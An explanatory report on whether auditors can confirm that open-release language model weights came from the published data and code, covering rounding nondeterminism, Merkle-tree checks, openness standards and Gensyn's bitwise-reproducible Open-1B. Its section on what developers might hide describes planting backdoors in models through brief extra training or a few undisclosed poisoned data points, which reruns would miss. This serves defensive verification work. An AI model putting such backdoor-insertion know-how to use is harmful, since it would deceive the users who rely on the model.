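# Can outsiders check that released model weights came from the published data and code?

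## How weights are trained, and why a rerun gives different ones

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does with any text it receives. Even a small modern model has more than a billion of them. Many developers publish only the weights. A few also publish the training data, the training code and usually copies of the model from intermediate points in training. This report calls that a fully open release, and OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are examples. Such a release implies that running the published code on the published data produced the published weights. How could an outsider tell whether that is true, or whether the developer secretly altered the weights along the way?

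An auditor, meaning a third party who checks the developer's account, could run the published code on the published data and compare the result with the released weights. But training a large model from start to finish is expensive, and even an auditor who can pay for it and follows the recipe exactly will get different weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took a one-billion-weight model from DataDecide, a public collection of training runs, and trained it twice more with the original code, data and random seed. The starting weights matched the original's bit for bit, yet the reruns produced models that differed from the original and from each other, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

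So an auditor can learn very little from a mismatch alone. Designing a better test requires understanding what training computes and where two runs of the same code on the same data diverge.

### One training step

Training starts with random weights and improves them through many small updates. Each update, called a training step, changes all the weights using one batch of data. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the batch, and the code combines the errors into a single number, the loss. The code then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into an update.

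Open-1B, a model of 1.6 billion weights from the company Gensyn, will serve as the example for scale, since Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published its recipe in full. Its optimizer is AdamW, a common choice. Leaving out two refinements (a correction for the earliest steps, and a slow shrinking of the weights), each weight w with gradient g changes like this:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

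v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The quantities m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square. The optimizer keeps both for every weight from step to step, and together they make up the optimizer state.

Each training step depends on the optimizer state, m and v, as well as the current weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, and only some checkpoints include the optimizer state. The weights alone are enough to use the model but not to replay the run, which means recomputing part or all of it from a published checkpoint, data and code. An auditor who had to restart m and v from zero would get a different next step even on a perfect computer. Open-1B's weights take 16 bits each, while m and v each take 32 bits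 per weight, so the optimizer state takes up four times as much space as the weights. The run lasted 80,957 steps, and the developers released a checkpoint for every hundredth step.

Training also uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in some models, switch off random parts of the network during learning (a technique called dropout). These numbers come from a generator that starts from a single integer, the seed. In the DataDecide runs, the seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Once a developer publishes the seed, others can reproduce the same random numbers. On paper, each training step then follows exactly from the one before, and the seed, data and code fully determine the final weights.

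### Rounding

Computers, though, round nearly every result, because they store most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. BF16, the 16-bit format that holds Open-1B's weights, keeps between two and three decimal digits, so decimal arithmetic with three significant digits is a fair model of this rounding.

Take the numbers 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, and add them from left to right. The sum 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the other 0.004 gives 1.004 again, and again it rounds to 1.00. Now start with the two small numbers. Their sum is 0.008, which needs no rounding, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008 rounds to 1.01. In symbols:

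(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Every addition followed the rounding rule. The answers differ because the numbers were grouped differently, which means that floating-point addition is not associative.

Keeping more digits during the calculation and rounding at the end often removes differences caused by the order of addition, but not always. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives two examples of adding three numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in two different orders, and then rounding to 16 bits. The two orders give the same result for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, but for 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2, the results differ in the last bit.

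A flipped bit in one weight matters because it affects the other weights. The next training step computes its gradient from the altered weight and uses that gradient to update the others, and this repeats for tens of thousands of steps.

### Where two honest runs part ways

**The order of a sum inside one chip.** Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of this work, splits each sum among many threads, its smallest units of execution. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of addition: each thread adds up the values it holds, the threads of a warp (32 on an NVIDIA chip) combine their partial sums, and the warps combine theirs through shared memory. This is faster because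 many additions happen at once. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. However, the grouping then depends on how many threads share the work and how many numbers each one holds.

Different chips have different numbers of compute units, so software divides the same multiplication differently on each. Srivastava and colleagues add that caches and memory delays also vary from chip to chip, which changes the order in which the pieces finish. For some operations, that order directly affects the result. In atomic additions, threads add their contributions to a shared total as they arrive, so the grouping can change even between two runs on the same chip. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that such additions are common when the code computes gradients through attention,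 the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.

The choice of method can also change. Some software times several implementations as it runs and uses the fastest, which may add numbers in a different order. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix arithmetic, chooses its method based on the matrices' dimensions, and NVIDIA does not fully disclose the arithmetic each method uses. Yang and colleagues had to infer it by feeding in a huge number, its negative and a tiny number at chosen positions and checking which placements made the tiny number vanish from the result. In some cases the driver assembles the final machine code when a program loads, so a driver update can change the last bits of a result even if the program is unchanged.

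A processor can compute a × b + c with two instructions, rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition, or with one fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only at the end. The results can differ. For example, suppose the processor rounds to three decimal digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 + 0.00495. The exact product is 1.0201. With two instructions, the product rounds to 1.02, and the sum, 1.02495, rounds to 1.02. With a fused instruction, the sum is 1.02505, which rounds to 1.03. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, fuse these operations where they can, but in different places for different chips.

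*Hawkeye* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's tensor cores, the GPU circuits for matrix multiplication, accumulate products in hardware-specific internal formats, even though the chip's individual operations follow the common standard for floating-point arithmetic. A matrix instruction can add a whole group of products to a running total and round only once. Rhyner and colleagues point out that vendors round intermediate values differently for the short number formats that make training cheaper, so chips from different makers give different bits even when they sum in the same order. The published specification for one family of these formats leaves the rounding and the order of summation to the manufacturer.

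**Very small numbers.** A 32-bit floating-point number has full precision down to roughly 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, called subnormal numbers, keep fewer digits the closer they are to zero, and they slow the hardware down. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs compute with them by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero. A value that is nonzero on one machine is therefore zero on another, and any later calculation that divides by it or scales it up will show the difference.

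Publishing the random seed does not guarantee that a rerun will draw the same random numbers, because each platform has its own generator. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip each draw a different series of numbers from the same seed. On an NVIDIA GPU, the generator also spreads its draws over many parallel lanes, so the value in a given position can depend on how the software split the work. Srivastava and colleagues found that, on their own machines, the standard dropout function gave varying results for long inputs even with a fixed seed, so they wrote a replacement. These differences are far larger than rounding errors, and two runs with different random draws diverge immediately and completely.

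The data loader is the code that distributes training text to the GPUs, and in most systems the order of the text depends on how many GPUs there are. If there are eight documents, each step uses four, and the loader gives every GPU an equal, unbroken stretch of the list, then two GPUs start with documents 1, 2, 5 and 6, while four GPUs start with 1, 3, 5 and 7. The two runs therefore take their first step on different text, regardless of rounding. Real loaders also add a separate shuffle and queue for each GPU. An auditor using one graphics card to replay a step from a cluster of 48 needs exactly the text that all 48 read in that step, so Open-1B's developers defined a single sequence of text that does not depend on the machines.

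**Sums across machines.** In a large run, each GPU computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the cluster adds these gradients together. The grouping of the additions matters, as it does inside a chip. The cluster can add four gradients one at a time around a ring, as ((a + b) + c) + d, or in pairs, as (a + b) + (c + d). NVIDIA's communication library chooses a scheme based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the wiring between them. When Donaghy and colleagues redid one such sum on a single device, the result matched the cluster's to about one part in a hundred billion, but not bit for bit.

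Averaging can also cause differences, because it involves division. In three-digit arithmetic, dividing 2 by 3 gives 0.667, but a GPU that rounds 1/3 to 0.333 and then multiplies by 2 gets 0.666. Donaghy and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy between processors, which divide, and NVIDIA's software, which multiplies by the reciprocal. It can appear whenever the divisor is not a power of two.

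Faults can also change the weights. Large runs use many GPUs for weeks on software that keeps changing, and *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) reports that bugs and hardware glitches can silently corrupt the computation and be discovered only much later. A developer may therefore publish, in good faith, an inaccurate account of what the machines did.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

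A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues insist on the distinction because developers' existing tools provide determinism at best.

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, has a deterministic mode that uses repeatable versions of its operations and stops with an error where none exists. But according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the framework does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases, individual commits or platforms, and a CPU and a GPU may give different results even with identical seeds. Yang and colleagues report that Intel's mathematical library repeats its results bit for bit only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number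 of threads all stay the same. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility across chip architectures for any routine in cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations.

Even the weaker property takes some care to obtain. The steps in vLLM's *Reproducibility* for a training set-up built on vLLM include removing one fast attention package, switching on a deterministic mode, and fixing the scheme for sums across GPUs to a ring. Terms also vary between sources. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* uses "reproducible" for runs that follow the same path given the same seed, settings, hardware and software, which is close to what this report calls deterministic.

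Rhyner and colleagues found that reproducing a training run exactly can depend on how the work is split across GPUs. They trained a model on two GPUs, repeated the run, and got the same result bit for bit. When they split the model over four GPUs and changed nothing else, some of its predictions differed before training began, and the loss then took a different course. They therefore separate three requirements: the same bits on a repeated run, the same bits when the work is split differently, and the same bits on another vendor's hardware. A developer repeating last week's run on the same cluster needs only the first, but an auditor at home with one graphics card from another vendor needs all three.

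Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU, keeping the software version, seed and deterministic settings the same. Reruns on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but each type produced different weights from the other two.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

If two parties could reproduce the same weights bit for bit, they could easily confirm the match by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Open-1B's weights take up about 3.2 gigabytes, but two people can check that they hold the same weights by reading out one line of text. A dataset manifest lists every data file with its hash, so it identifies exactly which files the developer means, though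 it cannot show that the training run read them.

A long run has thousands of checkpoints to compare, and a Merkle tree can summarise them in a single hash. The developer hashes every checkpoint to make the tree's leaves, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any checkpoint changes the root, so publishing the root commits the developer to the whole history.

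Suppose a run has eight checkpoints, and an auditor who has replayed it builds a second hash tree. If the two roots match, so do all eight checkpoints. If they differ, the two parties compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4. If those match, the first difference is among checkpoints 5 to 8, so they compare the hashes that cover 5 and 6. One more comparison finds the first checkpoint that differs. Each comparison halves the number of checkpoints left to search, so a tree with one leaf for each of Open-1B's 80,957 steps would need seventeen comparisons below the root. The parties then disagree only about the computation between two neighbouring checkpoints, which is small enough for somebody else to redo.

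All of this works only if the weights match bit for bit. A hash doesn't show how close two sets of weights are, so weights that differ in one last digit fail to match just as weights from an unrelated model do. Srivastava and colleagues observe that ordinary hardware differences would therefore make the tree comparison fail in every audit, even when the developer is honest. The auditor must either remove those differences or give up hashes, compare the weights as numbers, and set a tolerance, the largest difference between replayed and published weights that the auditor will accept.

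### What a developer might leave out

The concern is an unreported modification, meaning any change to the weights, data or procedure that is missing from the published account. Such a change can be made at three points in a training run.

The simplest way to release weights that don't match the published data and code is to edit them after training. The developer completes the run as described, then adjusts the weights, for instance by training for some extra steps on private text, and publishes the result as the final checkpoint. All the earlier records are genuine, so the only discrepancy is between the last record and the published weights.

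An edit during training is harder to locate. The developer changes the weights or the optimizer state partway through, or inserts steps that the log omits, and then continues as documented. Every later step follows correctly from the altered state, so an auditor who replays only the last part of training will find nothing wrong. A developer can also train less than it claims. Srivastava and colleagues, who write about companies that train models for paying clients, list under-training to save money among the things a dishonest company might try.

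A developer can follow the published training procedure exactly but use undisclosed data, either by adding documents that the release omits or by replacing a few of the published ones. The purpose might be to spread misinformation, tilt the model's opinions, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Donaghy and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments with poisoned training data, stress that a backdoor may need only a few data points. For comparison, Open-1B's training text contained 400 billion tokens.

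Researchers disagree about what a check against such changes must show. Some accept an independent rerun that produces a similar model. Others want anyone with an ordinary computer to be able to repeat every training step to the last bit. A less demanding proposal is to replay parts of the run and accept differences within a tolerance. Still others would skip reruns and rely on cryptographic proofs of the computation, or on protected hardware that certifies what it ran.

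## The view that a similar model is enough

Most fully open releases already meet the least demanding standard. Anyone with enough computing power can follow the published recipe, get a comparable model, and study how it came to behave as it does. The new weights will differ from the published ones, but a second laboratory that repeats an experiment doesn't expect identical readings either. An independent rerun with a new seed or rewritten code can also reveal that the developer's result depended on a lucky seed or a bug, which an exact replay would reproduce.

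The best argument for this view is the research that such releases have made possible. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, on public text in a fixed order, so they could match every checkpoint to the text the model had been trained on by then. They found that a passage's position in training does not affect whether the model memorises it. They also found that after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, the larger models began to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the data. When they retrained the last 7% or 21% of a run with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, the models showed less gender bias on a benchmark. That experiment required the original text and a way to retrain part of the run, but the weights did not have to match an earlier run bit for bit.

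Researchers can also use another group's data to test their own ideas. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They tested whether their design learns faster than that of OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They ran OLMo 2's data-loading code, saved the tokens exactly as OLMo 2 had read them, and trained their own design on the tokens from the first 20,000 steps. Their model with one billion weights reached a loss of about 2.75, against 2.84 for OLMo 2, and matched OLMo 2's loss with 46% fewer tokens. Their model with seven billion weights needed 30% fewer. They had changed the optimizer and parts of the network on purpose, so nobody expected identical weights.

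Published data also help other researchers avoid misleading results. Many researchers take a model with undisclosed training data and improve it by rewarding correct answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Olmo 3* that if the undisclosed data contained the test questions, rewarding the model for something irrelevant can seem to work as well as rewarding correct answers. If the data are published, researchers can look for the test questions and remove them.

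### What the releases contain

*OLMo* (2024) documents Ai2's first release in this series. The release included more than 500 checkpoints, the metrics recorded during training, and tools for reproducing the order of the data and looking up which data the model was trained on at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation, and Ettinger and colleagues describe the third. Another project, Marin, began at Stanford University in 2024, and a nonprofit called Open Athena now does most of the development. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper about building an open search agent, Marin's developers promise on their website to share everything, including their discussions and failed experiments.

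| Release | Training data and their order | Checkpoints | Code and records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Public text, already split into tokens, with a script that rebuilds every batch | 154 per model | Training and evaluation code, raw benchmark scores | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Full training data, whose exact token sequences others can recover by running the data loader | Thousands | Training code, recipes, logs | Walsh and colleagues; Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
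| Olmo 3 | The actual tokens used to train the base models, and the larger pools they came from | All intermediate checkpoints | Training and data code, logs | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus | Code that rebuilds the data from public datasets | Intermediate and final | Training code, logs, evaluation suites | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Marin | The sources of all the data | Model weights | Code, discussions, results of successful and failed experiments | *Project Greenhouse* |

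When these developers call their work reproducible, they mean that others can repeat the procedure. Biderman and colleagues say they want their work to be "fully reproducible", so they list public code, public data and the script for rebuilding the batches. They do not promise that a rerun will give identical weights. Ai2's web page *OLMo 2* offers "reproducible training recipes" alongside open data and code. Hernández-Cano and colleagues document their data processing so that others can replicate the results. Ettinger and colleagues want outsiders to be able to change any stage of development, and Marin's developers want to spread the practical knowledge needed to build such models. An outsider could do all of this without reproducing the original weights exactly.

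### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the definition requires a developer to publish the complete code for training and running the system, the weights, and a description of the training data, but not the data itself. The description must be detailed enough that someone with the right expertise could build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data.

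The main reason for this exception is that many developers may train on text they have no right to republish. Hatta gives three common obstacles: the text may contain personal information, be under copyright, or have been collected under a legal exception that allows text and data mining but not redistribution. Missing licences also make it unclear what can be republished. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, have no licence.

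Permissions also change over time. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away with a robots.txt file, and many have added rules against AI crawlers in recent years. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the rules in force in January 2025 to web text collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones. A developer who had already published the full text could not have removed those tokens from other people's copies.

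The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, objects to the exception. For ordinary programs, open-source rules require the "preferred form for modification", the version a programmer would choose to work on, which is the source code. The Conservancy argues that a description of the data does not meet this requirement, because a substantially equivalent dataset is not the original one. It adds that the definition therefore does not require that others be able to reproduce the scientific process that produced the system.

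Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of the Linux operating system, has its own guidelines for what it may include. Hatta reports that some Debian community members say most models that meet the Open Source AI Definition would fail those guidelines, because nobody may redistribute their training data as source.

The natural reply to both objections is that a stricter rule would exclude any developer who may lawfully train on a text but not republish it, such as a hospital with a model trained on patient records. Even Hatta, who argues for exact repeatability, describes the data rule as a pragmatic compromise. But the legal obstacles do not stop every developer. Ai2 (2025) reports that it released the full 5.9-trillion-token dataset behind Olmo 3.

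The compromise is reasonable for deciding which systems people can freely use and modify. But the Conservancy is right that it is a poor test of where a set of weights came from. An auditor who builds a comparable model from similar data learns very little about whether the developer trained on the data it described.

### The Model Openness Framework

White and colleagues ask for more in the highest of their three release classes. Class III covers the model's architecture, final weights, and documents describing its performance and data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, the highest, adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints. Class I lists 17 components in total, two of them optional. It also requires training logs and, where they exist, the optimizer states from key stages of training, which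 an auditor would need to replay part of the run.

Class I requires an open licence for every required component except datasets, which developers may release under any licence or none. They may also link to raw datasets online, provided that they publish the preprocessing code. Apertus's developers do something similar by publishing code that rebuilds their data from public sources. But rebuilding the data this way relies on those sources staying online and unchanged, and a link alone, unlike a hash, does not identify which version the developer used.

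Developers classify their own releases, usually with a web tool that awards a badge. Others can dispute a classification, but White and colleagues otherwise rely on developers' honesty and the damage a false claim would do to developers' reputations. A Class I badge therefore means the developer says it has published the required components. Nobody has checked that the weights came from those components, and Hatta points out that even an outsider with all 17 may not get identical weights from a rebuild.

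### Why developers stop there

Few people could afford to retrain a large model even once. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips to train and evaluate a model with 32 billion weights, which they estimate cost $2.75 million at two dollars per chip per hour. The main training run of the largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights, used around six million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. That would cost about $12 million at the same hourly price, but this figure is rough because Apertus was trained on a different chip.

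Large training runs also rarely go according to plan, and a developer would have to record every departure for others to repeat one exactly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues extended their run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion and doubled the batch size partway through. Once, the loss of the largest model became an invalid number, probably because of a hardware fault, and they returned to an earlier checkpoint and replayed the steps. Later they tried a shorter, 8-bit number format that made training about 26% faster. After roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, so they went back and continued in the old format.

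The final weights may come from more than one run. Walsh and colleagues continued training their model with seven billion weights three separate times from the end of its main training, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and then averaged the three models. For the models with 13 and 32 billion weights, they averaged four such runs, one of them three times as long as the others. Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies of their largest model in parallel for one stage, merged them, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. An auditor who wanted the exact published weights would have to repeat each run in its original data order and then the averaging. Someone who only wants a comparable model can skip the failed trials and choose new random orders.

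These reasons explain why developers publish recipes without going as far as exact replay, but they do not make a similar model better evidence of where the published one came from.

### Where the comparison fails

A rerun that produces a similar model can rule out some false accounts. If a developer had secretly trained on far more text than it reported, a rerun of the published recipe would probably give a noticeably weaker model, and the auditor could then ask what was missing. This check works best for large omissions that affect overall performance.

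This check can easily miss smaller changes. Suppose a developer follows its recipe, then trains the finished model for a few hundred more steps on private text to plant a backdoor before publishing it. An auditor reruns the recipe and gets a model with similar benchmark scores and different weights. The auditor would have seen much the same thing if the developer had published the model without the extra training, because the backdoor need not affect benchmark scores and the weights would have differed anyway, as they did in reruns of the DataDecide model. The rerun therefore gives the auditor almost no evidence about whether the developer made the extra change.

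The same problem arises with undisclosed data. For research on data poisoning, Hernández-Cano and colleagues mixed a small number of artificial examples into the early training text of Apertus and published those examples. Together with some book passages for studying memorisation, the examples made up about 2 billion of the roughly 8.6 trillion tokens of first-stage training data. Another developer could add such text without disclosing it and publish everything else. A rerun on the published data would probably give a model with similar scores, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

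Training a similar model shows that the recipe works, but not that the published weights came from that recipe. Donaghy and colleagues conclude that open weights and an open recipe are not enough for verification, and that outsiders cannot fully verify today's open models.

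## The view that every training step should be exactly repeatable

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. Most people do not compile the programs they use but download a binary, the machine-readable file that someone else produced from the source code. An attacker who takes over the compiling computer can add malicious code to every binary without changing the published source, so people who read the source will find nothing wrong.

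The remedy is a reproducible build, one in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a binary that matches the published one bit for bit. Compilers tend to write incidental details, such as the time of compilation, into their output, so developers have to remove each one. A volunteer can then compile the program and compare hashes. If an attacker has added code to the published binary, the hashes will differ. Hatta reports that Debian, Tails and NixOS, three projects that distribute versions of Linux, have put substantial effort into reproducible builds, and that independent testers publish their results for Debian.

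The same rule would remove the auditor's main difficulty with language models, which is that even honest reruns give different results. If every honest rerun gave identical bits, any difference would mean that either the rerun or the developer's account was wrong, and nobody would have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

### Hatta's case for reproducible training

Writing in June 2026, Hatta begins with copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License, which require anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. He points out that this helps users only if the source really does produce the program they run. Users of ordinary software can check this by compiling the source. A language model's weights, however, depend jointly on the data, code, settings, random draws, software versions and hardware, and nobody can detect tampering by reading through a trillion numbers.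 He argues that the only way left to audit the weights is to check that the claimed inputs produce them.

He sets out seven requirements for such an audit. The developer should list every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training text, the optimizer state at each checkpoint and a description of the software and hardware that others can check by hash. Running those inputs should reproduce the published weights bit for bit. The developer should either name the hardware an auditor needs or supply libraries that remove the differences between machines. Since few users will retrain a model, independent bodies should do it for them and publish the hashes. Two requirements concern future systems that rewrite their own training code. Such a system should keep a signed log of every change it makes to itself, and each change should leave it as checkable as before, though Hatta concedes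 that no existing design has been shown to do this. Finally, the checks must be affordable, or developers will ignore them.

Hatta cites two results as evidence that exact repeatability is achievable. In 2022, Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model by recording and replaying the random choices and patching the operations whose results varied. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same finished model 1,000 times and got identical output each time, but this involved no training. Neither result involved training a large language model on one vendor's chips and replaying the training on another's.

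Where exact repetition is not feasible for large models, Hatta would let the developer state a tolerance and a statistical test for meeting it. He also considers it unrealistic, at 2026 prices, to expect most organisations to reproduce a model with a trillion weights. He would therefore start with small models for particular domains and accept checks in which third parties rebuild only samples of the training run. This also addresses his concern that strict rules would favour the few companies able to pay for compliance.

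The concession weakens the comparison with software. A compiler usually finishes in minutes or hours on one computer, so a volunteer can repeat the whole build and notice a change anywhere in it. An auditor who replays only a sample of training steps will miss a change made in any other step.

### What Gensyn released

Open-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, applies the strict version of this view. Donaghy and colleagues call it the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 24 layers and 1.61 billion weights, and its mostly conventional design borrows from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma models. The developers trained it on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code and mathematical text, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips across six machines. Training took 80,957 steps over about a month.

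The developers published the training text, the code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step and a hash for every step. To produce the hash, each GPU hashes its share of the weights, optimizer state and gradients, together with the text it has just processed. They also released an audit tool that replays training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs.

The developers left out dropout and every similar technique that adds randomness to learning, so random numbers determine only the starting weights and the order of the text.

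### How RepOps fixes the arithmetic

All of the model's arithmetic goes through RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. The library covers every step of training, including matrix multiplication, attention, the loss and the optimizer. Gensyn wrote each operation to return the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

RepOps computes every sum in one fixed order. That does not mean adding one number at a time. Gensyn's *Internals*, the documentation for the library, explains that each operation divides a sum into blocks whose size is the same on every GPU. Suppose the block size is four and a sum has eight terms. Every chip then computes

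(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) + (a₅ + a₆ + a₇ + a₈)

even if it has enough memory to take all eight at once. A chip with more memory can still work faster by computing more entries of the result matrix side by side, because each entry is a separate sum and the entries do not affect each other.

The model's designers avoid most of the problem in the largest multiplications by quantizing weights and intermediate values, which means rounding them to 8-bit integers, and adding the products in 32-bit integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so the order of the additions makes no difference. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold about 130,000 of them. One GPU processes 16,384 tokens at a time, which keeps the sums well within the limit. For one part of the gradient through attention, where GPU code often relies on atomic additions, the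 designers use 64-bit fixed-point numbers. These are integers with an implied scale, so the order doesn't matter there either.

Where the arithmetic does use floating point, chips handle some operations differently, so RepOps limits every machine to what the least capable one can do. According to Donaghy and colleagues, it never uses fused multiply-add instructions, so every chip rounds once after multiplying and again after adding. It also replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every machine, because Apple GPUs do so anyway.

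Functions such as exponentials need separate treatment because chips approximate them in different ways. Gensyn uses its own correctly rounded versions, which return the representable number closest to the true value, so two chips that run them get the same result.

RepOps produces random numbers with a counter-based generator, which computes each value directly from the seed and a position. The five-thousandth weight therefore starts at the same value whether one GPU generates all the starting values or 48 GPUs share the work.

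Requiring exact repeatability also limits how developers can repair a training run. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, the gradient in the first part of the network grew to more than 1,000 after about 2,000 training steps, while the rest of the network trained normally. The developers ruled out the data order, the fixed summation order and the learning rate, and traced the fault to quantization, which rounded values to 8 bits. The model was learning its own step sizes, the distances between neighbouring rounding levels, and these grew larger than the weights, leaving little but rounding error. The usual remedy for unstable low-precision training is to round up or down at random, in proportion to how close each level is. That would have required using the counter-based generator in the optimizer, so the developers instead used a fixed formula to recompute the step size from the current weights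 at every training step. This solved the problem and added about 2% to the time per training step.

### Adding up gradients from 48 GPUs

During most of the run, each training step used 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches of four sequences, one after another, and added up their gradients. The cluster then had to combine the 48 gradients in an order that a single computer could later repeat.

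Within a machine, Donaghy and colleagues replaced the sum in NVIDIA's communication library with an operation that first moves the numbers and then adds them. Each of the eight GPUs handles one eighth of the weights. The GPUs send each other the relevant pieces of their gradients, which involves no arithmetic and so no rounding. Each GPU then adds the eight contributions for its own piece, always in order of GPU number.

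Between machines, the cluster adds the totals in pairs. If G₁ to G₆ are the totals from the six machines, it computes

((G₁ + G₂) + (G₃ + G₄)) + (G₅ + G₆)

Six is not a power of two, so the last pair has no partner in the second round and is combined with the others at the end. To compute an average, the cluster multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal instead of dividing.

### Replaying one step on one computer

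Suppose an auditor with a single graphics card wants to check step 30,001. The audit tool works through the whole cluster's share of the step, one GPU at a time:

1. Load the published checkpoint for step 30,000, which holds about 3 gigabytes of weights and 13 gigabytes of optimizer state.
2. Work out from the seed and the data files which 1,152 sequences the cluster read in the next step.
3. Process the six small batches that the first GPU handled, and add their gradients.
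4. Do the same for the second GPU and add its gradient to the running total, then continue through the eighth. Multiply by the reciprocal of eight to get the first machine's average.
5. Repeat this for the other five machines, combining their averages in the cluster's pairing order, and multiply by the reciprocal of six.
6. Apply the optimizer, hash the result and compare it with the published hash for step 30,001.

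The auditor's computer processes 288 small batches one after another, while the cluster needed only six rounds. Storage could also be a problem, since one full gradient in 32-bit numbers takes more than 6 gigabytes. The tool therefore adds two machines' results as soon as both are ready, instead of waiting for all six. At most three results exist at any time, and the tool stores waiting results on disk, so memory holds only the two it is adding.

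Most steps take more work to check than this example because the checkpoints are a hundred steps apart. To check step 30,050, an auditor would have to start from the same checkpoint and replay the 49 steps in between. Each of those steps has its own published hash, so the auditor can check them too.

### The model's quality

Open-1B is considerably weaker than OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size that Ai2 trained on ten times as many tokens. Donaghy and colleagues compared the two after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

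| Benchmark | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 25.4 | 31.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 36.2 | 26.1 |

Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, where questions have four options, and about 50% on WinoGrande, where they have two. Open-1B does little better than guessing on either. It clearly beats the larger run only on the science questions.

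The developers blame the small token budget. Reproducible arithmetic made training roughly five times slower than with standard software, and they could not afford a longer run. But 8-bit training may also have contributed. They chose it because RepOps runs much faster on 8-bit integers than on the usual 16-bit numbers. When they trained the same architecture on the same text in the same order, using standard software and 16-bit numbers, the loss drifted about 0.2 away from Open-1B's. That is about as much as Open-1B's loss on unseen text improved between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. The comparison with OLMo 2 1B cannot separate the two causes, because the models differ in both respects.

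### Whether one hash proves the training

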